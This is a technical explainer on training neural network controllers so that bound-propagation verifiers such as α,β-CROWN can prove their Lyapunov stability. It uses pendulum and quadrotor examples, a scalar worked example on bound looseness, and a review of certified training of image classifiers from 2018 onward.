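# Training neural controllers so that bound propagation can verify their Lyapunov stability

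## The stability condition and how a verifier checks it

A neural controller is a neural network that takes in the state of a machine, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and outputs a command for its motors. Before trusting one with a real machine, an engineer would like a proof that it brings the machine to rest at the intended point. Such proofs usually use a Lyapunov function, which is a function of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Researchers now often train a controller and a Lyapunov function together, then run a verifier, a program that has to prove that the function decreases from each of infinitely many states. The verifiers discussed here use bound propagation, which computes bounds that are guaranteed to hold for every state in a box. When those bounds are loose, the proof can take hours or fail even though the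 controller is stable. Since 2018, researchers have worked on training methods that tighten such bounds, first for image classifiers and later for controllers.

### The pendulum and its certified region

Time runs in steps. If x(t) is the state at step t and u(x(t)) is the controller's command, the next state is

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(x(t))),

where f describes the physics. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the command depends on the state and the next state on the command. Take a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. Its state consists of the angle θ from the upright position and the angular speed ω. With the mass, length, friction and time step that Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) give in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, one step reads

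θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.05 ω(t)

ω(t+1) = ω(t) + 0.05 (19.62 sin θ(t) − 2.67 ω(t) + 26.67 u(t)).

The sine term is gravity pulling the pendulum away from upright, the next term is friction, and the last is the motor. The task's difficulty depends mostly on the torque limit. In the easy setting, the motor can exert 8.15 times gravity's maximum torque. In the hardest, it can exert only a third of gravity's maximum, so it cannot hold the pendulum still more than about 19 degrees from upright.

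For a pendulum that hangs down and loses speed to friction, mechanical energy comes close to being a Lyapunov function. The upright pendulum with a neural network at the motor has no such ready-made quantity, so V has to come out of training. Write x* for the target state and x′ for the successor of x. The requirements are V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 at every other state, and

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x)

for a fixed κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V falls to about half a percent of its starting value within 50 steps.

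No controller with a weak motor can achieve this from every starting state. The set of starting states from which the system converges to x* is its region of attraction. Its exact shape usually can't be computed, so papers certify an inner part of it. They fix a threshold ρ and a box B around the target, called the region of interest, and claim stability for the states in B with V(x) < ρ. A set where V lies below a threshold is called a sublevel set of V.

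There is a practical difficulty. Verifiers of this type accept boxes as input, while the sublevel set takes its shape from V, which may itself be a network. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore stated the condition over the box. For every x in B, at least one of these must hold:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so that the state lies outside the claimed region; or
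- x′ is in B, and V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x).

This suffices because, at any state in B with V below ρ, the first alternative fails and so the second holds. The successor is therefore still in B, and its V is lower, so still below ρ. The same argument applies to every later state, and V shrinks towards zero along the whole trajectory. Since V is zero only at x*, the state converges to x*.

Earlier methods required the decrease condition to hold on all of B, then certified the largest sublevel set that fits inside B. Yang and colleagues give a small example in which this leaves out safe states. Let a point in the plane move by x′ = x + 0.1u with the controller u = −x, let V be the squared distance from the origin, and let B be the square from −1 to 1 on each axis. Every step shrinks the state to 0.9x, so the whole square is safe, and the new condition certifies all of it. The older method certifies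 only the largest circle inside the square, which leaves out about a fifth of the area. On harder systems, the older requirement can be impossible to meet because B contains states from which no controller of the given strength can recover. When Yang and colleagues trained a controller for a six-dimensional quadrotor under this requirement, they could always find violations.

### One function that must not be positive

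A verifier for neural networks bounds numbers, so the "or" and the "and" in the condition have to become arithmetic. Let σ(z) = max(z, 0), the function that machine learning calls a ReLU, and let B run from lᵢ to hᵢ in coordinate i. Shi and colleagues write the violation as

g(x) = min{ ρ − V(x), σ(V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + Σᵢ [σ(x′ᵢ − hᵢ) + σ(lᵢ − x′ᵢ)] }.

The second entry of the minimum is the sum of the amount by which V fails to fall fast enough at x and the distance by which the successor leaves the box on any side. None of these terms can be negative, so the sum is zero only if all of them are zero, which expresses the "and". The first entry is at most zero exactly when V(x) ≥ ρ. The minimum is at most zero if either entry is, which expresses the "or". The stability condition thus becomes g(x) ≤ 0 for all x in B. Inside the claimed region, g is zero where the condition holds and positive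 where it fails.

Training can satisfy the condition trivially by making V exceed ρ almost everywhere. Then g is at most zero on nearly the whole box, but the certified region shrinks to almost nothing, so training needs another term that rewards a large region.

The function g does not check that V is positive away from the target. Yang and colleagues get this for free from the shape of V. They use either

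V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

or the quadratic form (x − x*)ᵀ(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*), where φ is a neural network, R a trainable matrix, I the identity matrix and ε a small positive number. The matrix RᵀR never has negative eigenvalues, and adding εI makes them all strictly positive. The term with R is therefore positive whenever x differs from x*, whatever values training gives to φ and R, and both forms vanish at x*. They treat the controller in the same way: its command is φ(x) − φ(x*) plus the command that holds the target (with a separate network φ), clipped to the motor's limits, so that the target is an equilibrium from the start.

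So far the controller has had access to the true state, which is called state feedback. Real machines often measure only part of the state. In output feedback, the pendulum's controller receives only the angle, and a second network, the observer, helps estimate the full state. Each step updates the estimate using the known physics and adds a correction that depends on the difference between the actual measurement and the predicted one. Yang and colleagues design the correction so that it is zero when the two measurements match, so a correct estimate stays correct.

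The proof now has to cover wrong estimates too. In all the formulas above, x becomes the true state together with the estimation error, and V becomes a function of both. This doubles the dimension, from two to four for the pendulum and from four to eight for a quadrotor with a lidar sensor. The expression to bound also grows, because it includes the observer and two copies of the dynamics, one for the true state and one for the estimate.

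### From intervals to linear bounds

Computing the exact maximum of such a function is intractable in general. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that the corresponding exact problem for image classifiers with ReLUs is NP-complete, and that Reluplex, an early exact solver, could need several hours for a network with 300 neurons. Fast verifiers instead compute a certified bound, a number that is provably at least as large as g everywhere in the box. If the bound is at most zero, the condition holds on the whole box. A positive bound is inconclusive, because it may be positive only due to looseness, the gap between the bound and the true maximum.

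Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to get such a number. It replaces every quantity in the calculation with a lower and an upper bound and passes the pair through one operation at a time. Addition adds the corresponding bounds, multiplication by a negative weight swaps them, and a ReLU is applied to each. This takes little more computation than evaluating the network, but it ignores how the quantities depend on each other. For example, take one coordinate x of the moving point above, with x between −1 and 1. The command u = −x also lies between −1 and 1, so IBP puts the successor x + 0.1u between −1.1 and 1.1 and cannot show that it stays in the box, even though it equals 0.9x. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that the IBP bound can be quite weak for networks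 in general, but argue that training can adapt a network until the bound is tight.

CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps the relations by carrying linear functions instead of pairs of numbers. Only the nonlinear operations need approximating. Suppose the input y of a ReLU lies between a and b. If a ≥ 0 the ReLU equals y, and if b ≤ 0 it equals zero; both cases are exact. If a < 0 < b, two straight lines enclose it:

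αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ b(y − a)/(b − a), with any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two end points of the ReLU's graph. Its error is largest at the kink, where it equals −ab/(b − a), or 0.75 for y between −1 and 3. For the lower line, Zhang and colleagues choose α = 1 when b ≥ |a| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU.

Other operations have their own linear bounds. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial for control engineers, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) bound the sine in the pendulum's physics with tangents and secants, and the products in a quadratic V with standard linear envelopes.

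The calculation then runs backwards from the output. To bound g from above, CROWN replaces each nonlinear operation by its upper line where the operation's coefficient is positive and by its lower line where the coefficient is negative. It then multiplies through the preceding linear layer and repeats both steps until only the state remains. The result is a linear function c·x + d that lies above g on the whole box. Setting each xᵢ to the upper edge hᵢ where cᵢ is positive and to the lower edge lᵢ otherwise gives this function's maximum over the box without a search. Verifiers usually state the problem the other way round, as showing that a function is positive by bounding it from below, and then minimize the linear bound over the box in the same way. The lines at each neuron depend on the range from a to b of its input, so that range must be computed first. Running the same backward procedure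 from that neuron's input gives the tightest range, while plain interval arithmetic takes less computation.

### Splitting the state space

A linear bound can be too loose to prove a true inequality. Let q(x) = −0.5 − ReLU(2x − 1) for x between 0 and 2, and suppose we want to show q ≤ 0. The true maximum is −0.5. The input of the ReLU runs from −1 to 3, so the area rule sets the slope of its lower line to α = 1. The ReLU has a negative coefficient, so the upper bound on q uses this lower line, which gives q ≤ 0.5 − 2x. This bound reaches 0.5 at x = 0, so it doesn't prove q ≤ 0.

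The verifier next cuts the interval at x = 1. On the right half the ReLU is always active, the bound is exact, and q is at most −1.5. The left half still gives a bound of 0.5, so the verifier cuts it again at x = 0.5. Each piece then lies entirely on one side of the kink, which makes both bounds exact at −0.5 and completes the proof. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, splits any box whose bound is inconclusive, bounds the parts, and continues until every part passes or it finds a violation.

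In the same example, setting α = 0 would have made the first bound −0.5, and no split would have been needed. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both use, adjusts such slopes by gradient steps. The α in its name refers to this adjustment, and the β refers to its method of including constraints from neuron splits in the bounds. Splitting neurons is usual for networks with thousands of inputs, but controllers have few inputs, so here the verifier splits the box of states instead. It can halve the longest edge or, as Li and colleagues often prefer, the edge with the largest |cᵢ|(hᵢ − lᵢ), along which the linear bound varies most. A graphics processor handles tens of thousands of boxes at once.

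Many boxes pass quickly because Yang and colleagues bound the alternatives of the condition separately, and a box on which V provably stays above ρ needs no further work. Boxes near the target are harder to verify, because at x* both V(x′) and V(x) are zero and the inequality holds with no margin. Yang and colleagues therefore changed the splitting rule to favour cuts at x*. Li and colleagues instead allow a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ in their code example. With κ = 0.1, this proves only that V settles at or below 10⁻⁵, so the state may stay in a tiny neighbourhood of the target without converging to it.

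Dimension adds the most to verification time. Halving every edge once makes 4 boxes for the pendulum with state feedback and 256 for the eight-dimensional quadrotor. A run that reaches its time limit returns "unknown", which neither proves nor refutes stability. Verification usually takes more than one run, because Yang and colleagues find the largest certifiable ρ by bisection and verify again at every trial value.

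α,β-CROWN remains the strongest tool of its kind. It won both tracks of the field's 2026 competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, with 2,344.0 points in the main track against 2,278.6 for the runner-up, Vibecheck. One of the benchmarks, LSNC-ReLU, poses the Lyapunov problem for a planar quadrotor. Its designers replaced the physics with a small ReLU network trained to approximate it, which spares the verifiers the sines and cosines; a proof there concerns the approximation and not the original equations.

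### Looking for violations at single states

Before computing any bounds, the verifier usually searches for a counterexample to the condition. The standard method is a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, used here to maximize g. The attack starts from many random states in the box, moves each a small step in the direction that increases g, returns any state that has left the box to its edge, and repeats. Each step needs only a gradient, so the attack takes very little compute. If it finds a state with g > 0, the condition is false.

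If the attack finds nothing, the condition may still be false. Gradient steps can stop at a local maximum that is not the global one, and they can miss a small region of violations that lies between the starting points. The form of g also makes the search harder. Wherever the condition holds with a margin inside the claimed region, every ReLU in the second entry outputs zero, so g is constant at zero and its gradient gives no search direction. More starting points and smaller boxes make the attack more reliable, but it still cannot prove that the condition holds.

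Training can use an attack to find individual states where g is positive, then lower g at those states by gradient descent on the two networks. But even when g is at most zero throughout a box, the certified bound may be well above zero, and the verifier then has to split the box repeatedly. Training can instead minimise the bounds that the verifier will compute, because CROWN consists of differentiable operations and gradients can pass through it to the weights of both networks. Each training step then takes more computation.

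## Why bounds are loose on a closed loop, and what training can change

Whether training against bounds is worth the extra computation depends on where the looseness comes from. Some comes from the physics, which training cannot change. The rest depends on the weights of the controller and V, and on the width of the boxes.

### Where the looseness comes from

Much of the looseness comes from feedback. In the pendulum, the motor works against gravity. If the controller's torque exactly cancels the gravity term 19.62 sin θ, then for angles between 0 and 0.5 radians the gravity term lies between 0 and 9.41 and the motor term between −9.41 and 0. Interval bound propagation adds the two ranges and gets −9.41 to 9.41 for a sum that is zero at every angle. Multiplied by the time step, this range leaves the next speed uncertain by 0.47 radians per second in either direction. Feedback control consists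 largely of such cancellation, so interval bounds are loosest on the terms that make the loop stable.

The state also enters g twice through V. The decrease condition compares V(x′), which depends on x through the physics and the controller, with V(x), which depends on x directly. Interval arithmetic can use a value of x from one end of the box in V(x′) and a value from the other end in V(x).

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, recover part of the cancellation while still working with intervals. They enclose the controller between two linear functions of the state. They then multiply the controller's slope by the system's sensitivity to the command and add the product to the system's own slope. They do this before separating the effects that raise the next state from those that lower it, so opposite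 effects cancel before the intervals are formed. CROWN preserves such cancellation throughout the expression, including V, and its bounds become loose only at nonlinear operations.

If a ReLU switches within the box, its upper line lies above its graph by at most a quarter of the width of its input range. A motor limit amounts to two more ReLUs, one for each end of the allowed range. If the command exceeds the limit throughout a box, the clipped command is constant and its bound is exact. It is harder to bound the command tightly on boxes where the motor reaches its limit for some states but not others.

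Linear bounds on smooth operations are loose because the operations are curved. Over a range of width w, the straight line joining two points of the sine's graph is off by at most w²/8. For a product, a single linear bound can be off by the product of the two widths. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, the planar quadrotor's horizontal acceleration is −sin θ (u₁ + u₂)/m, which multiplies a sine by the sum of two commands that also depend on θ. A quadratic V also contains products of the state's coordinates.

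All these errors shrink as boxes get smaller, with the square of the width for smooth operations. On wide boxes, the bounds can be almost uninformative. The pendulum's region of interest runs from −12 to 12 radians, nearly four full turns, and over that range we know only that the sine lies between −1 and 1.

Boxes that cross the edge of the claimed region are also hard to verify. Such a box may contain states outside the region where V does not decrease, as well as states inside it, where V is below ρ. Every state satisfies one alternative of the condition, but neither alternative holds on the whole box, so the verifier has to split boxes along the edge. Bisection on ρ makes this problem more likely, because it raises ρ until the region comes close to states that violate the decrease condition.

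### An example with one state and one weight

Let the state be a single number x with x(t+1) = x + 0.5u. The controller is u = −kx, with one trainable weight k, and V(x) = |x|. For κ = 0.1, the decrease condition says that

D(x) = V(x′) − 0.9 V(x)

must be at most zero. Since x′ = (1 − 0.5k)x, this holds at every x when k lies between 0.2 and 3.8.

Take k = 1 and the box from 0.5 to 1. Here D(x) = 0.5x − 0.9x = −0.4x, so the true maximum is −0.2, at x = 0.5. Interval bound propagation proceeds as follows:

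- The command u lies between −1 and −0.5, so 0.5u lies between −0.5 and −0.25.
- The successor x + 0.5u lies between 0 and 0.75, and so does V(x′).
- The term 0.9V(x) lies between 0.45 and 0.9.
- D is therefore at most 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30.

To reach 0.30, x would have to be 1 where it enters the physics directly, and 0.5 in the controller and in V(x). The bound is positive, so the verifier halves the box. The bound is then +0.05 on the left half and −0.05 on the right half. Splitting the left half again gives bounds of −0.075 and −0.125, which completes the proof with three boxes.

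The same calculation works for any box from a to b with a > 0 and any k from 0 to 2. The interval bound is b − 0.5ka − 0.9a, so the box passes when

b/a ≤ 0.9 + 0.5k.

The limit applies to the ratio of the ends, so boxes must become narrower in proportion to their distance from the target. With k = 1 each box can reach from a to 1.4a. Covering the states from 0.01 to 1 then takes 14 boxes, because 1.4¹⁴ is the first power of 1.4 above 100. With k = 0.3 it takes 95 boxes, and with k = 2 only 8. (These counts assume that the verifier places its cuts ideally. Repeated halving takes somewhat more.)

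Linear bounds are exact in this example. CROWN combines x and 0.5u into (1 − 0.5k)x before applying the box's limits, and V is also linear on positive states, so CROWN returns a bound of −0.2 on the box from 0.5 to 1. At all three gains, one box is enough to verify all states from 0.01 to 1.

The bounds become loose again as soon as the verifier's computed range for x′ includes zero, where V has its kink. For k = 1 and the box from 0.25 to 1, plain interval arithmetic gives x′ a range of −0.25 to 0.875, although x′ is never below 0.125. CROWN then has to bound |x′| from above with one line spanning both sides of the kink, and its bound on D rises from −0.1 to +0.23. Such shortcuts are common in training. Shi and colleagues, for example, use interval bounds for the hidden layers of their networks to save computation, and CROWN for the rest. The bounds are also loose when the box really contains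 the kink. On the box from −1 to 1, the best linear bound is 0.5, while the true maximum is 0. In real systems, hidden neurons, motor limits, sines and products add similar gaps.

### Violation, margin and looseness

On any box, the certified bound on D is the true maximum of D plus the looseness. If the true maximum is positive, the condition fails somewhere in the box, and the maximum is the size of the worst violation. When the maximum is negative, its distance below zero is the margin, and the box passes if the margin is at least as large as the looseness.

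The table gives these quantities for interval bounds on the box from 0.5 to 1, at five values of k. The last column gives the number of boxes needed from 0.01 to 1.

| k | x′ | True maximum of D | Looseness | Interval bound | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95x | +0.05 | 0.475 | +0.525 | no proof possible |
| 0.3 | 0.85x | −0.025 | 0.5 | +0.475 | 95 |
| 1 | 0.5x | −0.2 | 0.5 | +0.30 | 14 |
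| 2 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.5 | +0.05 | 8 |
| 3 | −0.5x | −0.2 | 0.75 | +0.55 | 20 |

Counterexample-guided training lowers the violation. At k = 0.1 every positive state is a counterexample, and the gradient there raises k. Once k reaches 0.2, the condition holds everywhere and the loss is zero, so training can stop. But at k = 0.2 the allowed ratio b/a is exactly 1, so no interval bound on a box of positive width can pass. At k = 0.3, 1 and 2 the loss is also zero and has no gradient, although the number of boxes differs by a factor of 12.

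Between 0.3 and 2, the looseness is constant and equal to the width of the box, so the whole saving comes from the margin. Training can also require a margin at single states, without computing any bounds. For instance, *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) requires V to fall at a rate of at least a fixed ε, rather than just to fall.

The gains k = 1 and k = 3 show the opposite case. Both halve |x| at every step, so they have the same margin at every state, and no loss computed from D at single states can distinguish them. Yet k = 3 needs 20 boxes and k = 1 only 14, because the larger gain overshoots the target and widens the range of the command, which loosens the interval bounds. Yang and colleagues add weight penalties to counterexample-guided training, which are meant to reduce this kind of looseness, but in this example a penalty on k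 would also reduce the margin whenever k is below 2.

The certified bound is the sum of violation, margin and looseness, so minimising it takes all three into account. The bound's derivative with respect to k is −0.5a below k = 2 and +0.5b above it. Gradient descent therefore raises k when it is below 2, even where the counterexample loss is zero, and lowers it when it is above 2. It settles at k = 2, which also needs the fewest boxes.

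The numerical value of a bound means little by itself, because replacing V with V/2 halves every bound in the table but verifies no additional box. Training therefore has to fix the scale. CT-BaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, does this by setting ρ to 1 and adding a loss term that keeps the region large. The width of the training boxes also matters, because bounds get looser as boxes widen, even if the true maximum stays the same. On boxes much wider than those the verifier will end up with, minimising the loss mostly means reducing the networks' slopes, whether or not this helps to stabilise the system. This is a reason to split boxes during training, as CT-BaB does.

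The weights with the smallest bound need not be the ones an engineer would choose. With k = 2, the example reaches the target in one step, but its first command from x = 1 is −2, compared with −0.3 for k = 0.3. The squared commands over the whole trajectory add up to 4 for k = 2 and 0.32 for k = 0.3. The state is also more sensitive to measurement noise with k = 2. If each measurement of x has an independent random error, the state eventually fluctuates as much as the errors do with k = 2, but only 28 percent as much with k = 0.3.

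In larger networks, training could instead produce a sluggish controller, because small slopes keep the bounds tighter. Shi and colleagues compare verification time and the size of the certified region, but report no figures for energy, settling time or sensitivity to noise. How much certified training worsens control performance on their systems is therefore unknown.

### The vanishing margin near the target

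In the scalar example, D(x) = (0.1 − 0.5k)|x| for k up to 2, so the margin shrinks in proportion to the distance from the target, and the interval boxes have to shrink with it. With k = 1, getting a hundred times closer to zero takes about 14 more boxes. No finite number of boxes reaches zero, because the interval bound on a box from 0 to b is b, which is positive however small b is.

Linear bounds handle that box correctly when V = |x|, provided that a cut lies exactly at zero, but not when V = x². For k = 1, the best pair of straight lines on the box from 0 to b leaves a bound of about 0.017b², while the true maximum is zero. A linear upper bound on a box that touches the target can't be negative at the target, where the true function is zero, and any slope in the wrong direction makes it positive nearby. *Hyperlyve* (2026), a verifier for ReLU networks, has the same problem in continuous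 time, where V's rate of change must be negative. Its V is piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant on each piece and only the physics needs linear bounds. This makes the bounds tighter at small values, but in practice the method still leaves out a small region around the target.

Other kinds of verifier have this problem too. The solver dReal decides inequalities up to a small numerical tolerance. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) explains that near the target, the violation dReal searches for is always within that tolerance of being true. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) notes that points arbitrarily close to the target can therefore look like counterexamples, both to such solvers and to neural network verifiers.

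The simplest treatment is to leave a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium out of the proof. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, do this when they use the solver dReal, though they don't need it with Z3, and they call it common practice. The resulting guarantee is weaker than asymptotic stability. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes it as practical stability, which itself needs some further conditions. Li and colleagues give a continuous-time version with two levels c₁ < c₂. If V falls fast enough wherever it lies between the levels, and no trajectory can leave through the sides of the box, then every trajectory that starts with V at most c₂ reaches c₁ in finite time and stays at or below it. Many engineers would accept this guarantee when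 c₁ is small.

A complete proof treats the neighbourhood separately. In *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023), Liu and colleagues split the dynamics near the target into a linear part Ax and a remainder r(x), whose derivative is zero at the target. They take V = xᵀPx, with P chosen so that the linear part alone changes V at the rate −xᵀQx for a positive definite matrix Q. If the derivative of r has norm at most m in the neighbourhood, the mean value theorem gives ‖r(x)‖ ≤ m‖x‖, and so

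dV/dt ≤ −(λ − 2‖P‖m)‖x‖²,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. It is now enough to check that 2‖P‖m < λ. The factor ‖x‖², which made the margin vanish, has dropped out of the inequality. Since m tends to zero as the neighbourhood shrinks, the check succeeds on some neighbourhood with room to spare, and the proof covers the target itself.

*Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) varies this idea by dividing by a higher power of the distance, for systems whose leading terms are not linear. A solver such as dReal can then check the condition near the target, along with the conditions on the outer shell and the boundary of the box. *Verifiable Error Bounds* instead uses a condition on second derivatives, which need not vanish at the target. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning* needs a separate analysis near the target because its fixed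 margin ε cannot hold where V stops changing. These results are for continuous time, but the argument could carry over to discrete time. A ReLU controller is exactly linear close to the target unless one of its neurons switches at the target.

Most of the splitting takes place at small values of V. The first version of *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024) plots the centres of all the boxes at the end of training. For the pendulum with a strong motor and for a vehicle that follows a path, they cluster around the target. With a weaker motor, many of the pendulum's boxes instead lie where the angular speed is near zero, whatever the angle. In the six-dimensional quadrotor, most boxes have at least one coordinate close to zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if the centres were spread evenly, 47 percent of them would have at least one coordinate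 within a tenth of its range from zero.

An error in which states a proof excludes can leave much of the box unverified. Wu et al., whose method preceded that of Yang et al., meant to exclude only the states of a six-dimensional aircraft model where every coordinate was below 0.1 in magnitude, which make up a millionth of the box. Yang et al. found that the code excluded every state with at least one such coordinate, or 47 percent of the box. After Wu et al. corrected the code, Yang et al. could not get it to train a model for this system successfully.

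### Why the number of boxes grows with dimension

A grid that splits each of d coordinates into m pieces has mᵈ boxes. Shi and colleagues start training from such a grid and choose its spacing to suit the size of a training batch. Their 58,080 initial boxes for the two-dimensional pendulum amount to about 241 pieces per coordinate, while their 44,032 for the eight-dimensional quadrotor with a lidar sensor amount to fewer than four pieces per coordinate.

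Boxes that narrow towards the target follow the same rule. If the region is divided into nested shells, each half as wide as the one around it, and a box may be as wide as its shell's distance from the target, then each shell takes 4ᵈ − 2ᵈ boxes in d dimensions. That is 12 boxes in two dimensions and 65,280 in eight. If the boxes may be only half as wide, these numbers rise to 48 and 16.7 million. Doubling the width at which boxes pass therefore cuts their number by a factor of 4 in two dimensions and 256 in eight, so a modest increase in margin or reduction in looseness saves far more boxes on systems with more dimensions.

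Branch-and-bound needs fewer boxes than a grid because it splits only the boxes it fails to verify and can avoid splitting along coordinates that have little influence. The number of boxes still grows steeply with dimension. In the final verification of Shi and colleagues' trained controllers, α,β-CROWN visited 12 boxes for the pendulum with a strong motor, 154 million for the six-dimensional quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the eight-dimensional one, even though it started from the boxes already split during training.

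The count depends on more than dimension. Weakening the pendulum's motor raised it from 12 to 14,196 with the same two coordinates, and a four-dimensional cart with a pole on top needed 17,940, fewer than the two-dimensional vehicle. For much larger systems, Shi and colleagues suggest splitting the ranges of neurons during training instead of the state space.

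## What certified training of image classifiers established, from 2018

Researchers first trained networks against certified bounds to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. Training methods for controllers use bounds and schedules from this work and share its main puzzle, which is that training against tighter bounds often gives worse results.

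A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. For an image whose correct class is y, let dᵢ be the score of another class i minus the score of class y. The classification is correct when every dᵢ is negative. The robustness condition requires this for every image in a box around the original, where each pixel value may change by up to a fixed radius. The largest dᵢ therefore corresponds to the violation function g.

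Most comparisons use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with radii of 2/255 and 8/255, or two and eight of the 255 steps of brightness. Papers report standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy, the share for which a verifier also proves the answer correct on the whole box.

### A loss on worst-case scores

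Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, ln(1 + Σᵢ exp(dᵢ)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes. This loss increases with every dᵢ, so replacing each dᵢ with a certified upper bound over the box gives a number at least as large as the loss at any image in the box. Certified training minimises this number, called the robust loss. With one wrong class, a bound of +1 gives a loss of 1.31 and a bound of −2 gives 0.13. A bound below zero already proves that every image in the box is classified correctly, but the loss keeps falling as the bound decreases further, so minimising it also encourages a larger margin.

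The alternative is to train on the worst image that an attack can find. This does not prove that the network is robust, because the attack can miss a worse image even when the network is small. Gowal and colleagues attacked a small network's classification of a handwritten eight with 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starts, and the network still classified the result as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same box then found an image that the network classified as a two.

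Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained against linear bounds similar to CROWN's. They proved a test error below 5.8 percent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at radius 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) reported in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that linear bounds can slow training by a factor of hundreds.

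### IBP training and CROWN-IBP

Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds instead, which cost about as much as two ordinary evaluations of the network. Their loss is

L = (1 − m) L_clean + m L_bound,

where L_clean is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image, L_bound is the robust loss, and m is a weight that rises from 0 to 1/2. The radius also grows during training, from zero to its target. At radius zero the worst-case scores equal the ordinary ones, so training begins as ordinary training and the network can adapt as the boxes widen. They also merge the last linear layer with the subtraction of the scores before applying the intervals. Both scores depend on the same hidden values, and merging them preserves whatever cancels.

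The growing radius matters because interval bounds are extremely loose on an untrained network. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) calculated that for a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons, random weights and no ReLUs, the interval box around the outputs is on average about 18 times as wide as the smallest box that contains them. The factor multiplies with depth, so with six such layers it is at least 5,700. Zhang and colleagues report that training purely on interval bounds often diverges.

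With the schedule, IBP training beat more sophisticated methods. Gowal and colleagues reduced the verified error (100 percent minus certified accuracy) from 19.32 to 8.05 percent on MNIST at radius 0.3, and from 78.22 to 67.96 percent on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. They measured these errors with an exact solver, allowed it ten minutes per image, and counted every unresolved image as an error.

Networks trained with IBP suit interval bounds in particular. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with IBP at radius 0.3. Interval bounds failed to verify 10.68 percent of the test images, while CROWN, which is much tighter on ordinary networks, failed to verify 65.26 percent. One reason is that CROWN's linear lower bound on a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative can fall below zero, while interval bounds on a ReLU's output are never negative. Training a network with one kind of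 bound may therefore do little to help a verifier that uses another.

Their own method, CROWN-IBP, introduced the combination of bounds that CT-BaB later used for controllers. It bounds the hidden layers with intervals, then runs one backward CROWN pass from the output. In the classifier version, the loss uses a weighted average of the CROWN-IBP bound and the plain interval bound, which is valid because both bounds are. The weight on the CROWN-IBP bound falls from 1 to 0, so training has tighter bounds in the unstable early phase and ends on interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this lowered the verified error from 55.88 percent with IBP to 46.03 percent. At 8/255 the error was 66.94 percent, only about a point below the figure of Gowal and colleagues.

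### Tighter bounds, worse results

It seems odd for training to end on the looser bound. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues studied this systematically with five kinds of bound in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021). They measured each bound's tightness on one normally trained MNIST network by plotting the share of images the bound could certify against the radius and computing the area under the curve. They then trained new networks using each bound and certified them with the same bound.

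Besides IBP and CROWN, the table includes hBox, which uses intervals only at switching ReLUs, and DeepZ, which encloses each switching ReLU between two parallel lines. The CROWN-IBP row is for training that keeps the CROWN pass throughout. The last two columns give certified accuracy in percent for convolutional networks, at radius 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Bound | Tightness | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
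|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2 | out of memory |

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the loosest bound, gave the best result on both datasets. Across all the experiments, a tighter bound beat IBP only once, by 0.7 points on a dataset of clothing images.

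If one bound is always tighter than another, it certifies every image that the looser one certifies, whatever the weights. The best weights for the tighter bound are therefore at least as good as the best weights for the looser one. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that when training with a tighter bound gives worse results, gradient descent has failed to find the best weights, and they propose two causes.

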